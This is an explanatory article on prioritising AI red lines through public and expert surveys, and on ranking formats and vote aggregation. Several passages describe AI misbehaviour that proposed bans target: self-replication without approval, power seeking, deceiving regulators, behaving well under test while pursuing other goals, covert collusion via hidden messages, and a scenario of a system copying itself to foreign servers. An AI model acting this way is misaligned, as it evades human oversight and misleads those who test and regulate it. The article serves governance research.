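# Asking the public and experts which AI red lines to set first, and how to enforce them

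## What AI red lines are and why people are asked to rank them

An AI red line is a limit on artificial intelligence that nobody may cross, whatever benefit they expect from crossing it. By contrast, most safety rules weigh harms against benefits. Governments accept some road deaths, for example, because people gain so much from cars. Proposed red lines range from a ban on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons to a ban on chatbots that pretend to be human. Governments are unlikely to settle all of them at once, so campaigners and researchers have begun to ask citizens and specialists which limits should come first and how to enforce them. The term has at least three meanings, and what people are ranking depends on which one is used.

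### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

In law, red lines mostly restrict what people do with AI. Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology, bans social scoring, or rating people on their conduct and treating them worse for a low score. According to the OECD.AI blog post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the Act also bans subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities and some kinds of real-time biometric identification. Use red lines like these bind whoever deploys the system, so a city may not use software to score its residents in this way even if the software is capable of it.

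A behaviour red line restricts the AI system itself, and the duty falls on the developer. The best-known list came out of a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring Chinese and Western scientists together. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed it, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, Fu Ying. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries:

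1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
2. **Power seeking.** A system must not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. **Assisting weapon development.** A system must not substantially raise anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
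4. **Cyberattacks.** A system must not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
5. **Deception.** A system must not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The signatories called the list non-exhaustive. The line on power seeking concerns a system's actions, while the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern its capabilities, so a model could cross the cyberattack line without ever having attacked anything. The line on deception supports the others, because a safety test is worth little if the system can fool the tester.

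Schuett, Choi and colleagues at OECD.AI, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI use the term more strictly in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). They define a red line as a model capability that is unacceptable regardless of any safeguards. A "capability threshold", by contrast, pairs a capability with the safeguards that would make it tolerable. If a model can break into a power grid unaided, for example, a capability threshold lets its developer carry on after adding security controls and restricting access, while a red line in this stricter sense requires the developer to stop.

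Existing proposals fit the strict sense of "red line" only loosely. Schuett and colleagues reprint the IDAIS list as their example of red lines, yet its first entry allows a system to copy itself if humans approve, and human approval is a safeguard. At the 2024 Seoul summit, AI companies pledged to name the point at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", which describes a capability threshold. Campaigners still cite that pledge as a precedent for red lines. Schuett and colleagues also warn that no definition is universally accepted.

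The difference between banning a use of AI and banning a behaviour matters more when respondents have to rank red lines than when they only say whether they favour them. In the OECD.AI post's example of mass surveillance, a use ban means that nobody may deploy AI to watch public spaces. A behaviour ban means that an AI agent must refuse to track the neighbours' movements, even when its owner asks it to for home security. Two people who both tick "no AI mass surveillance" may therefore have quite different laws in mind, which different parties would have to obey.

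The two kinds of line are also at different stages. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that existing prohibitions mostly concern how people use AI, and that about half of those use bans are in binding law. The international debate centres on capabilities, and on making developers show before release that a model lacks the dangerous ones. People asked to rank a list that mixes both kinds must therefore compare limits that some governments already enforce with limits that still lack a workable definition. Many lists do mix them. The World Economic Forum (2025) applies the term "red line" to both harmful uses by humans and harmful autonomous behaviour by systems, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) groups "applications, capabilities and behaviors" together.

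### A call without a list

The push to rank red lines grew out of a campaign that deliberately did not settle on a list of them. On 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly began its high-level week, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* with The Future Society, a policy organisation, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. More than 200 prominent people signed it at launch, including ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state or government and a co-founder of OpenAI. The number of signatories later passed 300.

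In a short text, the signatories name engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of individuals including children, mass unemployment and human rights violations as dangers that AI could worsen, and warn that meaningful human control may become increasingly hard to exert. They urge governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They say the agreement should build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. About five weeks before that deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to produce a framework on AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

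The signatories did not say which red lines they wanted. The organisers state that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leave their definition to talks between scientists and diplomats. They do offer examples, which at launch covered four uses of AI (nuclear command, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, and impersonation of humans) and four behaviours (cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that nobody can switch off). By July 2026 they had added children's safety and large-scale persuasion to the uses.

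The call was meant to attract a broad range of signatories. When a reader of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* launch post regretted that the text never mentions human extinction, an organiser answered that the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The organisers do not say whether they left out the list for the same reason. But signatories certainly have to agree to less when the list is left open, so someone who campaigns against autonomous weapons and someone who fears self-improving software can both sign.

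Within days of the launch, commenters in the same thread disagreed about particular lines. One objected that a ban on self-replication would cover evolutionary algorithms, harmless programs that breed and select candidate solutions inside a computer. Another replied that copying within such a program is different from a system spreading itself from machine to machine. A third thought the most important line, on superintelligence, was missing. The organiser replied that a limit on self-improvement would cover the systems that come before superintelligence. The Call gives no way to settle this kind of argument about priorities. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, agreed that concrete red lines were the next step and said he had just run a workshop to prioritise them.

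CeSIA followed in November 2025 with a research agenda, *AI Red Lines*, posted on the Alignment Forum. One of its projects is a survey that would identify which red lines should come first and which mechanisms would best put them into practice. CeSIA suggests either a broad survey of civil society organisations or citizens' juries, which are groups of ordinary people drawn by lottery, but does not suggest polling the general public.

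The agenda also gives reasons why the order matters. Its author expects neither a sharp break between current models and superintelligence nor a big warning shot, so a useful line has to come before the point of no return, wherever that lies. But a line can also come too early. In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2, a language model that now looks weak, and a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. The author concedes that some red lines could do more harm than good. It therefore makes sense to choose only a few lines, and to choose them carefully, which is a reason both to prioritise and to let respondents reject an option outright.

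The agenda proposes to start by harmonising two company definitions of AI that automates AI research, which show how specific a chosen line would have to be. OpenAI's included a system that delivers a full generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. Anthropic's used effective training compute, a measure of computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and set the line at roughly thousandfold growth in one year, as much as two years brought on average between 2018 and early 2024. Most members of the public could say whether they want AI systems designing their own successors with nobody in charge, but few could choose between these two formulas.

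### Which limits, and what would enforce them

CeSIA's proposed survey contains two questions: which limits should come first, and which arrangements would enforce them. The IDAIS signatories also separated the two, listing five red lines and then setting out a roadmap for enforcement. Under the roadmap, governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, access to global markets would depend on meeting common standards, and developers would have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. The organisers of the Global Call also discuss enforcement separately. They expect it to combine a treaty, an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (the UN's nuclear inspectorate), and national regulators with powers to license, audit and punish.

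If a survey question combines a red line with a way to enforce it, the answers are ambiguous. Suppose a poll asks whether people support an international treaty against AI that copies itself. Someone might answer "no" because they see nothing wrong with self-copying, or because they fear it but have no faith in treaties.

The question of enforcement only makes sense once a specific limit has been named. A regulator can discover a social scoring scheme, shut it down and fine the operator. For behaviours that could lead to an irreversible loss of human control, the OECD.AI post argues that fines and criminal penalties deter nothing, and that developers must prove in advance that their systems will comply. It adds that the makers of today's large language models probably cannot do this. At a closed session in London in December 2025, experts convened by The Future Society raised a related obstacle,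 which is that a system might behave well when tested while pursuing other goals in the background. A respondent could therefore reasonably rank a limit first for importance and near the bottom for enforceability. A single ranking would hide that difference, so it is better for a survey to ask about enforcement separately for each red line.

### What asking is for, and whom to ask

Organisers may want to learn what respondents value, draw on what they know, or gain their acceptance of the result. These aims require different respondents, so organisers who don't choose between them are likely to recruit the wrong people.

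A dispute involves values if people would still disagree after agreeing on all the facts. At the London session, some participants wanted strict bans to protect children from powerful AI systems. Others warned that broad restrictions would infringe children's freedom of expression and keep them from learning to live with the technology. Engineers have no special authority on how to weigh these concerns. To learn what a population refuses to accept, organisers need a representative sample and extra effort to reach the people the harm would affect most.

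Setting red lines also takes technical knowledge, because somebody has to judge whether a danger is near, whether a test could detect it, and whether a proposed rule would also cover harmless software. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea for AI that does AI research, and even supporters saw problems. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. Interviewees also pointed out that self-improvement is hard to define when even an ordinary compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, arguably contains some intelligence. Questions like these are better put to people who build, test or regulate such systems, since a random sample of adults would mostly be guessing. Some of the experts surveyed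 by Schuett and colleagues also said the public lacks the technical knowledge, though the group as a whole still wanted public input. People who live with a harm may also know things about it that engineers do not.

Legitimacy concerns whether people will accept a rule, including those who would have chosen another. The OECD.AI post holds that having binding, enforced red lines would foster public trust. A separate argument for asking people first is that those who had a fair chance to take part have less reason to say the outcome was fixed by governments and companies. This requires involving members of the public, recruited by a procedure that outsiders can check, and probably also the governments and firms whose cooperation the rule needs. A poll with a flawless sample can measure people's values well but still confer almost no legitimacy if nobody has heard of it.

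The two options in CeSIA's agenda serve different purposes. A survey of civil society organisations would collect some expertise and show what a coalition is ready to campaign for, but these organisations are not a sample of the public, and many have already signed the Call. A citizens' jury could address values and legitimacy, but would have to rely on witnesses for technical knowledge.

Organisers who consult people about AI repeatedly use four methods. A poll puts fixed questions to a sample that should resemble the whole population, so it suits the study of values. An open consultation takes submissions from anyone, which widens access and can turn up arguments the organisers had missed, but respondents select themselves. A citizens' jury brings together a small group drawn by lottery (sortition) to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. An expert survey questions people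 the organisers chose for their knowledge, and its value depends heavily on who chose them.

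## Drawing up the list of options

People can only rank the red lines they are shown, so the organisers partly determine the result when they draw up the list. They have to collect candidates, merge duplicates, separate the bans from the means of enforcing them, make the options about equally specific, and write down what each would forbid and cost. They should then test the wording on people who know little about AI.

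### Collecting candidates

Organisers who use only one type of source will miss some kinds of red line. Existing law mostly yields bans on uses, while scientists' statements mostly yield bans on behaviours. Even two lists of behaviours can differ a lot. The World Economic Forum article has nine candidates: self-replication, breaking into computer systems, advising on weapons of mass destruction, physically attacking humans, impersonating a human, defaming real people, unauthorised surveillance, disclosing private information, and discrimination. The IDAIS list omits defamation and discrimination, while the Forum's omits power seeking and deceiving regulators.

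Workshops are another source of options. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* held six in the months after its launch, and report that the same six domains came up independently every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. One campaign convened all six workshops, which weakens this as evidence of agreement. The 76 experts at the London workshop named two more domains: AI control of critical infrastructure, and threats to human rights and justice. Mass surveillance is also missing from the six, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out, even though it is among the campaign's own examples of red lines. Anyone who used the six domains as their list of options would therefore leave out a limit on mass surveillance that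 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, have endorsed.

### What sorting can hide

The Future of Life Institute's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023) documents how raw ideas become a finished list. The institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, wanted to advise the UN on a planned agreement about digital technology. In March 2023 it consulted 41 people from 25 organisations, including DeepMind, the OECD and the Ada Lovelace Institute, in three rounds:

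1. Participants answered a survey with six questions and supplied 224 ideas. Of these, 93 were principles and 63 were commitments or actions. The other 68 were apparently answers to the remaining questions, which concerned the UN and its consultation process.
2. The institute's staff sorted the principles and commitments into groups of similar ideas, a technique known as pile sorting. Participants could then comment on the ideas online and vote them up or down. They cast 458 votes, 253 on principles and 205 on commitments.
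3. The institute presented the results in a one-hour group call, and participants could object to any part of them.

Unless the sorting had already merged many of the proposals, that is about three votes per proposal, so one or two people could decide whether an idea survived.

The sorting and summarising also changed what some proposals meant. One participant suggested that the UN agreement recommend "a general ban on non-human control" over nuclear launches. The institute's summary weakened this to "the consideration of a ban" and put it at the end of a bullet point about procedures for autonomous weapons, such as incident reporting and audits. Another participant wanted legislatures to stop AI organisations from facilitating repressive surveillance. Staff had grouped the commitments by who would carry them out, and they put this one under "independent third parties" because it also gave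 watchdog groups a role. The summary of that category covers best practices and auditing but does not mention surveillance.

Outsiders can see these changes only because the institute printed participants' original wording in an annex. But the annex contains only about two dozen of the 63 commitments and no vote counts, so nobody can check which proposals lost or how narrowly. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking two people to sort the proposals independently and by recording which option each raw proposal ended up in. They can also ask the people who made the proposals whether the new wording keeps their meaning.

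### One ban per option

At the London workshop, The Future Society recorded 18 proposed red lines under seven headings, and some of the red lines overlap. A ban on covert collusion, in which AI systems coordinate through messages hidden in ordinary-looking output, appears under loss of control, cyber capabilities and critical infrastructure. Keeping all three entries in a survey would distort the ranking, because splitting an option changes its score.

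But the three versions differ slightly. The loss-of-control version bans any model from developing or using hidden channels. The cyber version bans deploying any model that can do so, and the infrastructure version covers only models that might run systems like power grids. These differences matter if a reasonable person could support one version and reject another, and someone could well want the ban for power grids but think it excessive for every chatbot. Organisers who merge the three therefore have to choose how far the ban reaches, and should tell respondents what they chose.

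Some entries on these lists are not prohibitions. One of the London red lines is "mandatory contestability", meaning that people must be able to challenge AI-driven decisions that affect them. This requirement becomes a red line only if it is rewritten, for example as "no AI system may decide an asylum claim unless the applicant can appeal to a human". The children's safety item in the Global Call's examples combines a ban on generating child sexual abuse material with compulsory impact assessments and monitoring for all AI products aimed at children, so a single answer cannot show which of these a respondent wants.

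The assessments belong on a second list, of enforcement mechanisms. The World Economic Forum article also separates these mechanisms from the red lines. It lists registration, licensing and certification before a system's release, fines and liability afterwards, and continuous monitoring with automatic shutdown while the system runs. Candidate red lines taken from existing law need to be separated from their enforcement mechanisms too, since about half of the use bans in the middle-power study include a way of detecting violations.

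The remaining options should be about equally general. "Loss of control" covers many dangers, while the London ban on AI systems that update their own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) in real time covers one technique. If the two are ranked together, the broad option has an advantage, because anyone worried about the narrow one is also worried about the broad one.

Narrow options are also hard to make complete. The *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that nobody can ever finish a list of case-by-case bans, because anyone writing a rule against giving instructions for making an illegal drug has to anticipate every substance, phrasing and context. It proposes defining red lines by the patterns of reasoning that lead a model to dangerous outputs. That may help people who test models, but few members of the public could say whether they want to forbid a pattern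 of reasoning. Options between these two levels suit a survey better. For example, "an AI system copying itself to computers outside its developer's control" names a kind of act without listing every way of committing it.

### Criteria for a usable red line

According to the World Economic Forum article, a good red line has three properties. It is clear, so people can define and measure the behaviour. Crossing it is obviously unacceptable, meaning it causes severe harm and violates society's norms. And it is universal, applying in the same way across contexts, countries and times. The article adds that compliance should be difficult enough to improve safety engineering, so a line that a developer could satisfy with a simple output filter would achieve little.

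The article concedes that several of its nine candidate red lines fail. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and background knowledge. A paragraph that is useless to a novice might give a trained chemist the only information they lacked. Defamation law has grey areas and differs between jurisdictions. Countries also disagree about which groups to protect from discrimination.

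If organisers deleted every candidate that fails a criterion, they would lose weapons advice, which is also on the IDAIS, Global Call and London lists. It would be strange to stop people from ranking a danger highly because a rule against it is hard to draft. The criteria are more useful for deciding whom to ask about what. The public can judge whether crossing a line is unacceptable, and specialists can judge whether anyone could measure it. Organisers have to ask in more than one country to find out whether a line is universal.

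A candidate that fails only on clarity needs a better definition. The OECD.AI post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes listing cases that are definitely acceptable and cases that are definitely not, then working through the grey area between them until little ambiguity remains. Power seeking is its example of something hard to define. An AI system can gain some influence by answering persuasively, or gain resources by requesting more computing power to finish a harmless task, but it is not obvious that either should count. The post suggests forbidding actions that leave a system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Even this might cover an assistant that installs a useful program, so the definition would need a list of exceptions. The post considers self-replication easier to define because it involves identifiable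 actions and outcomes.

### Why options need costs attached

None of the Forum's three criteria covers the drawbacks of a ban, but CeSIA's research agenda, *AI Red Lines*, calls for a paper on the advantages, drawbacks and costs of different red lines. Its example of a line that would have done net harm is a ban on GPT-3-level models, which would have delayed the chatbots that people now use to translate, write and program. The agenda also raises the concern that if governments ban something that turns out to be harmless, fewer people will listen to the next warning, which may be about a system that really is dangerous.

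The example doesn't show that governments should always wait. The author adds that it was very reasonable to be cautious about GPT-2's successor, given the evidence available at the time. A town that evacuates before a flood that never comes has disrupted its residents' lives, but it may still have made the right decision. Governments can also repeal a mistaken ban, whereas they may be unable to undo a loss of control over AI. This is a reason to lean towards acting early, though a weaker one if the ban is in a treaty that dozens of countries would have to amend. The agenda therefore calls for legislation to include ways of updating the technical definitions.

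The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* saw the same trade-off. One feared that lines set too early "could handicap beneficial development". A former employee of a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Because a fixed rule allows no exceptions, it blocks some harmless actions, but nobody can get a harmful one approved by arguing for it.

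If an option mentions only the harm it would prevent, respondents have little reason to reject it, and the ranking mostly reflects which harms frighten them most. Respondents may also imagine quite different drawbacks. Participants in the London workshop discussed an outright ban on "online learning", in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use. Some spam filters work this way, so the ban as worded could affect ordinary email. They also noted that countries that are slow to bring AI into their critical infrastructure may suffer economically and socially. A respondent who knows this might still want to ban both online learning and AI in critical infrastructure, but rank those bans lower.

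Each option should therefore come with a sentence on who would lose what, and how certain the loss is. Campaigners who favour a ban have an interest in understating the losses and companies have an interest in overstating them, so each side should check the other's estimate before the survey goes out.

### One limit written three ways

The IDAIS limit on autonomous replication or improvement already exists in several versions, and the differences in wording change what it forbids. The IDAIS text requires explicit human "approval and assistance". In the announcement by the meeting's co-host FAR.AI, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the limit applies to systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve", with no mention of approval. The Global Call requires human authorisation but not assistance, and covers only significant improvements. If an engineer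 authorises a system to copy itself to a new server and the system does all the work alone, the Global Call's version allows this, but the IDAIS version forbids it because nobody assisted.

An organiser could turn the IDAIS limit into any of these survey items:

1. **Abstract.** "Should the law forbid AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people approve and help?"
2. **Concrete scenario.** "A company tells its AI system to keep a website running. Without asking anyone, the system copies itself onto rented computers abroad. The company finds out a week later. Should the law forbid companies to release systems that can do this?"
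3. **With its cost stated.** "Should the law forbid AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people approve and help? Companies would have to prove that each system complies before releasing it. New AI products, including medical ones, would reach the public about a year later."

The abstract item measures support for the principle that humans should stay in charge of what AI systems become. Respondents must decide for themselves what "copy" and "improve" mean. One person may picture a program escaping across the internet, and another a phone app updating itself overnight. The item also combines two acts, so someone who objects to copying but not to improvement has no good answer.

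In the scenario version, respondents judge whether one particular event is intolerable. They are more likely to picture the same thing, but the item no longer covers improvement. Someone could answer "yes" and still be happy for AI systems to design their successors. Respondents might also be harsher if the system had copied itself to avoid being switched off, whereas in this story it was trying to do its job.

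In the third item, respondents are asked whether the protection is worth a year's delay. The item repeats the abstract item's question word for word, so an organiser who gives the two to different random groups can attribute a gap in support to the added information. The year is a placeholder, and a real survey would need an estimate from specialists. Stating a ban's drawbacks also shows why copying and improving need separate items. Some companies already use AI to train and improve other AI systems, as participants in London pointed out. A ban on improvement would therefore disrupt existing work, probably much more than a ban on unapproved copying would.

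Wording can change measured support considerably, so results from the three items are not interchangeable. If 80% agree with the abstract item, a campaigner can say the public likes the principle, but not that it would accept the delay.

### Trying the wording on lay people

Organisers who have worked on a list for months no longer notice what is confusing about it. Survey researchers address this with cognitive interviews, in which people from outside the field read each item aloud, say what they are thinking and restate it in their own words. The interviewer then asks what they pictured when they read "copy itself", who would have to obey the rule, and what they think they would lose if it passed.

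Interviewers can also use the clear cases from the definition stage to test the wording. For example, they can describe a routine backup made by an engineer and an unapproved copy on a foreign server, and ask which one the rule forbids. If several people say it forbids the backup, the wording is wrong, even if a lawyer would find it precise. The wording of an item on mass surveillance is also wrong if half the interviewees think it binds the police and the rest think it binds the software.

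A dozen interviews are usually enough to find the worst misunderstandings, though too few to show how common they are. The organisers then rewrite the items and test them on new people, since anyone who has already discussed an item for ten minutes can no longer read it fresh.

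## Ranking questions and how to add up the answers

Once people understand the options, organisers have to choose a ranking question and a rule for combining the answers into one list. Either choice can change which red line comes first, even if nobody changes their mind. The table compares five common formats for a list of ten bans.

| Format | Respondent's task | Score for each option | Work for ten options | Typical failure |
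|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement ratings | Rate each option, say from 1 to 5 | Average rating | 10 ratings | Almost everything scores high |
| Full ranking | Put all the options in order | Borda count: one point for every option placed below it | One ordering of ten | Careless or incomplete lists |
| Pairwise votes | Choose between two options, again and again | Number of other options it beats | 45 choices | Too many questions, and majorities that go in circles |
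| Points to distribute | Divide a fixed number of points | Total points | One division | Some people put everything on one option |
| Best-worst scaling | Pick the most and least important in small sets | Times chosen as most important minus times chosen as least | 30 choices, in 15 sets of four | Weak separation of the middle options |

### Why ratings of bans bunch at the top

Agreement ratings are quick, but when people rate prohibitions, the averages tend to cluster near the top of the scale. An option is listed only if somebody considers it intolerable, so every item describes a serious harm. Respondents can also give as many high scores as they like, so someone who gives 5 out of 5 to a ban on self-copying AI can give the same score to nine other bans. Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013), in *An Introduction to the Application of (Case 1) Best-Worst Scaling*, note that average importance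 ratings often differ little because respondents never have to trade one factor against another.

Some respondents also give every ban the same rating to finish sooner, while others do so because they want all ten bans. An organiser who sees ten fives in a row cannot tell which kind of respondent gave them. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) calls the sincere version "valid straightlining" and recommends comparing pairs when items are so popular that ratings cannot separate them.

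Ratings are also hard to compare between countries. Louviere and colleagues point out that people use rating scales differently, partly for cultural reasons and partly because the labels are ambiguous. If respondents in one country avoid the ends of the scale, an average of 4.2 there may reflect as much concern as 4.7 elsewhere. This makes it harder to use ratings to find red lines that many governments could share.

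Some evidence is more favourable to ratings. In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick compared ratings with rankings using the 1980 General Social Survey, a large American poll. The two formats put the valued qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole, but gave different pictures of the underlying attitudes linking people's answers. Organisers who only need the overall order may therefore get it from ratings, provided the sample is large enough to detect small gaps.

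Ratings also let respondents reject an option. Hino and Imai (2008) describe critics of ranking who prefer ratings because respondents can judge each item's importance more flexibly. Someone who thinks all ten bans are a mistake can give all ten low ratings. In a ranking, they must put one ban first, and a campaigner could then count them as a supporter of the ban they only disliked least.

### Rankings, pairs and points

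A full ranking forces people to choose. The usual way to add up the answers is the Borda count. With n options, each respondent gives n − 1 points to their first choice, n − 2 to their second, and so on down to zero for the last. Some organisers give n points for first place and one for last. This adds one point per respondent to every option's total, so the final order stays the same as long as everyone ranks every option.

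The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes that ranking many candidates is hard because voters struggle to tell them all apart. Most people could probably name the AI danger that worries them most, but few have a view on which comes sixth or seventh.

Some respondents then stop trying. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* notes that people sometimes fill in rankings according to a geometric pattern on the page. The simplest pattern is what Australians call the "donkey vote", in which a voter numbers the candidates from the top of the ballot to the bottom (*Causal Inference with Ranking Data*, 2022). If every respondent sees the same list, these answers favour whatever the organiser put at the top. Shuffling the list for each respondent spreads the advantage evenly, though the careless answers still make real differences between the items harder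 to see. Atsusaka and Kim, two political scientists, treat such arbitrary answers as measurement error and have developed statistical methods to deal with it.

Pairwise votes are easier for respondents because they compare only two options at a time. But n options make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six options need 15 choices, ten need 45, and the 18 proposals from The Future Society's London workshop would need 153. Organisers can give each person a random selection of pairs and combine the answers, but they then learn less about each individual.

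An option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote is called a Condorcet winner. There isn't always one. Suppose three people rank three bans, and the first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever ban the organiser picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

Unlike these formats, asking people to distribute points shows how much more they care about one ban than another. In cumulative voting, each respondent divides a fixed number of points, say ten, among the bans as they like, and the totals determine the ranking. Someone who cares about a single issue can put all ten points on it, while someone with broad concerns might give one point to each of ten bans. The result can therefore depend heavily on how many single-issue respondents take part.

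Quadratic voting discourages respondents from putting all their votes on one option. Casting v votes for the same option uses v² credits, so five votes use 25. The economist Glen Weyl developed it as a system in which people buy votes with money, and critics object that the rich can afford more. A survey can avoid this by giving everyone 100 credits instead. A respondent could then cast ten votes for one ban or five votes for each of four bans, 20 in all. The drawback is that respondents have to calculate squares while considering subjects such as bioweapons.

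### Choosing the best and worst

Best-worst scaling avoids long lists and arithmetic. Respondents see three to five options at a time and pick the most and least important. If someone picks A as most important and D as least important from a set of four, the organiser learns the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

The sets follow a balanced design, in which each option appears equally often and is paired equally often with every other option. For example, Louviere and colleagues asked 420 Sydney residents about six weekend destinations in ten sets of three. Each destination appeared five times, twice with each of the others, so one person's score for a destination could range from −5 to +5. The average scores closely matched the trips people said they had taken over the previous year, with an R-squared of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect linear fit). Red lines can't be checked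 this way because there is no past behavior to compare the answers with, but the result suggests that the task captures real preferences. For ten red lines, 15 sets of four would have the same balance, with each red line appearing six times.

The method also works for long lists. In their other example, Louviere and colleagues used it to rank more than 70 academic journals. Each of the 529 respondents answered only 12 of the 864 sets of three journals, and the ranking came from combining everyone's answers. An organiser could rank a long list of proposed red lines this way without merging or dropping options.

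Best-worst scores separate the top and bottom better than the middle, because an option scores zero both when a respondent never picks it and when they pick it once as best and once as worst. This matters little if organisers only want the top three red lines. The scores are also relative, so they show that people consider one ban more important than another, but not whether they want either.

Sawtooth Software's *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?* recommends an "anchored" version for this problem, which measures scores against a threshold between important and unimportant. The paper also reports that best-worst scaling predicted individual answers more accurately than ten-point ratings or dividing points among items. Sawtooth sells software for such surveys, and its president, Orme, made the same case in a trade magazine, so the comparison is not independent. Organisers can get much of the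 benefit of anchoring by also asking about each ban, "Should this be forbidden, yes or no?" They can then use the best-worst task to rank the bans and the yes-or-no answers to see which ones people reject.

### One set of answers, three winners

Suppose 100 people rank three bans. A forbids AI mass surveillance, B forbids AI systems that give advice on weapons of mass destruction, and C forbids AI systems that copy themselves without approval. The answers are:

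- 40 people rank them A, B, C.
- 35 people rank them C, B, A.
- 25 people rank them B, C, A.

| Rule | A: surveillance | B: weapons advice | C: self-copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | **40** | 25 | 35 |
| Borda points (2, 1, 0) | 80 | **125** | 95 |
| Pairwise contests won | 0 | **2** | 1 |
| Runoff, final round | 40 | eliminated | **60** |

An organiser who counts only first choices will report that a ban on mass surveillance is the public's top priority, even though 60 of the 100 people put it last and it loses to each of the other bans by 60 to 40. The weapons ban has the fewest first choices, but it beats the surveillance ban by 60 to 40 and the self-copying ban by 65 to 35. It also wins on Borda points, which are a ban's pairwise votes added together, with 60 + 65 = 125.

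The self-copying ban can also win, under the runoff rule used in ranked-choice elections. The option with the fewest first choices drops out, and its supporters' votes go to their next choice. Here B drops out, its 25 votes go to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40.

B looks like the best choice for a red line that many parties must agree to, because nobody ranks it last. Counting first choices makes more sense if the organiser wants to know which campaign would have the most committed supporters. Organisers should announce the rule they will use before they see the answers. Otherwise a campaign against surveillance and a campaign against self-copying could each pick the rule under which it wins.

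### Splitting an option in two

Splitting a ban into several versions can also change which ban wins. Suppose the organiser replaces the surveillance ban with two, one for surveillance by governments and one for surveillance by companies. If the original ban's 40 supporters divide evenly, each version gets 20 first choices and the self-copying ban wins with 35, even though nobody has become less worried about surveillance.

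Under the Borda count, splitting an option can have the opposite effect. Suppose A stays whole, but the self-copying ban is split into a ban on copying to outside computers (C1) and a ban on copying within the developer's own network (C2). Suppose also that everyone ranks C1 immediately above C2. With four options, a first place is now worth three points. The totals are 195 for C1, 190 for the weapons ban, 120 for surveillance and 95 for C2, so self-copying has overtaken weapons advice.

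This happens because the 35 people who prefer self-copying to weapons advice now rank C2 between C1 and weapons advice. Each of their rankings used to put self-copying one point ahead of weapons advice, and now puts C1 two points ahead. The other 65 people rank C2 below both C1 and weapons advice, so each of their rankings still puts weapons advice only one point ahead of C1. Overall, the original 30-point lead for weapons advice becomes a five-point lead for C1.

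The example depends on almost everyone ranking C1 above C2. If five of the 100 ranked C2 higher, C1 and the weapons ban would tie. But more duplicates make the effect stronger. If there were three versions of the self-copying ban and everyone ranked them in the same order, the leading version would win by 295 to 255. Organisers could easily create this distortion by accident, since the ban on covert collusion appeared three times on the London list.

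Pairwise majorities are more robust here, since the weapons ban still beats each version of the self-copying ban by 65 to 35. Splitting a ban doesn't by itself change the ratings of the others either. When respondents distribute points, the effect depends on whether they divide the points they would have given the original ban or treat each version as a separate concern. In best-worst scaling, respondents who see two versions in the same set can pick only one of them as most important.

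Organisers who aren't sure whether to merge two options can give a random half of the sample a list that merges them and the other half a list that keeps them separate. If the two halves rank different bans first, the ranking depends on the list as well as on people's views.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A better formula for adding up rankings cannot remove all of these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet five conditions at once. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains them, in plain words they are:

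1. The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
2. It always produces an order, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail.
5. The group's order of any two options depends only on how people order those two.

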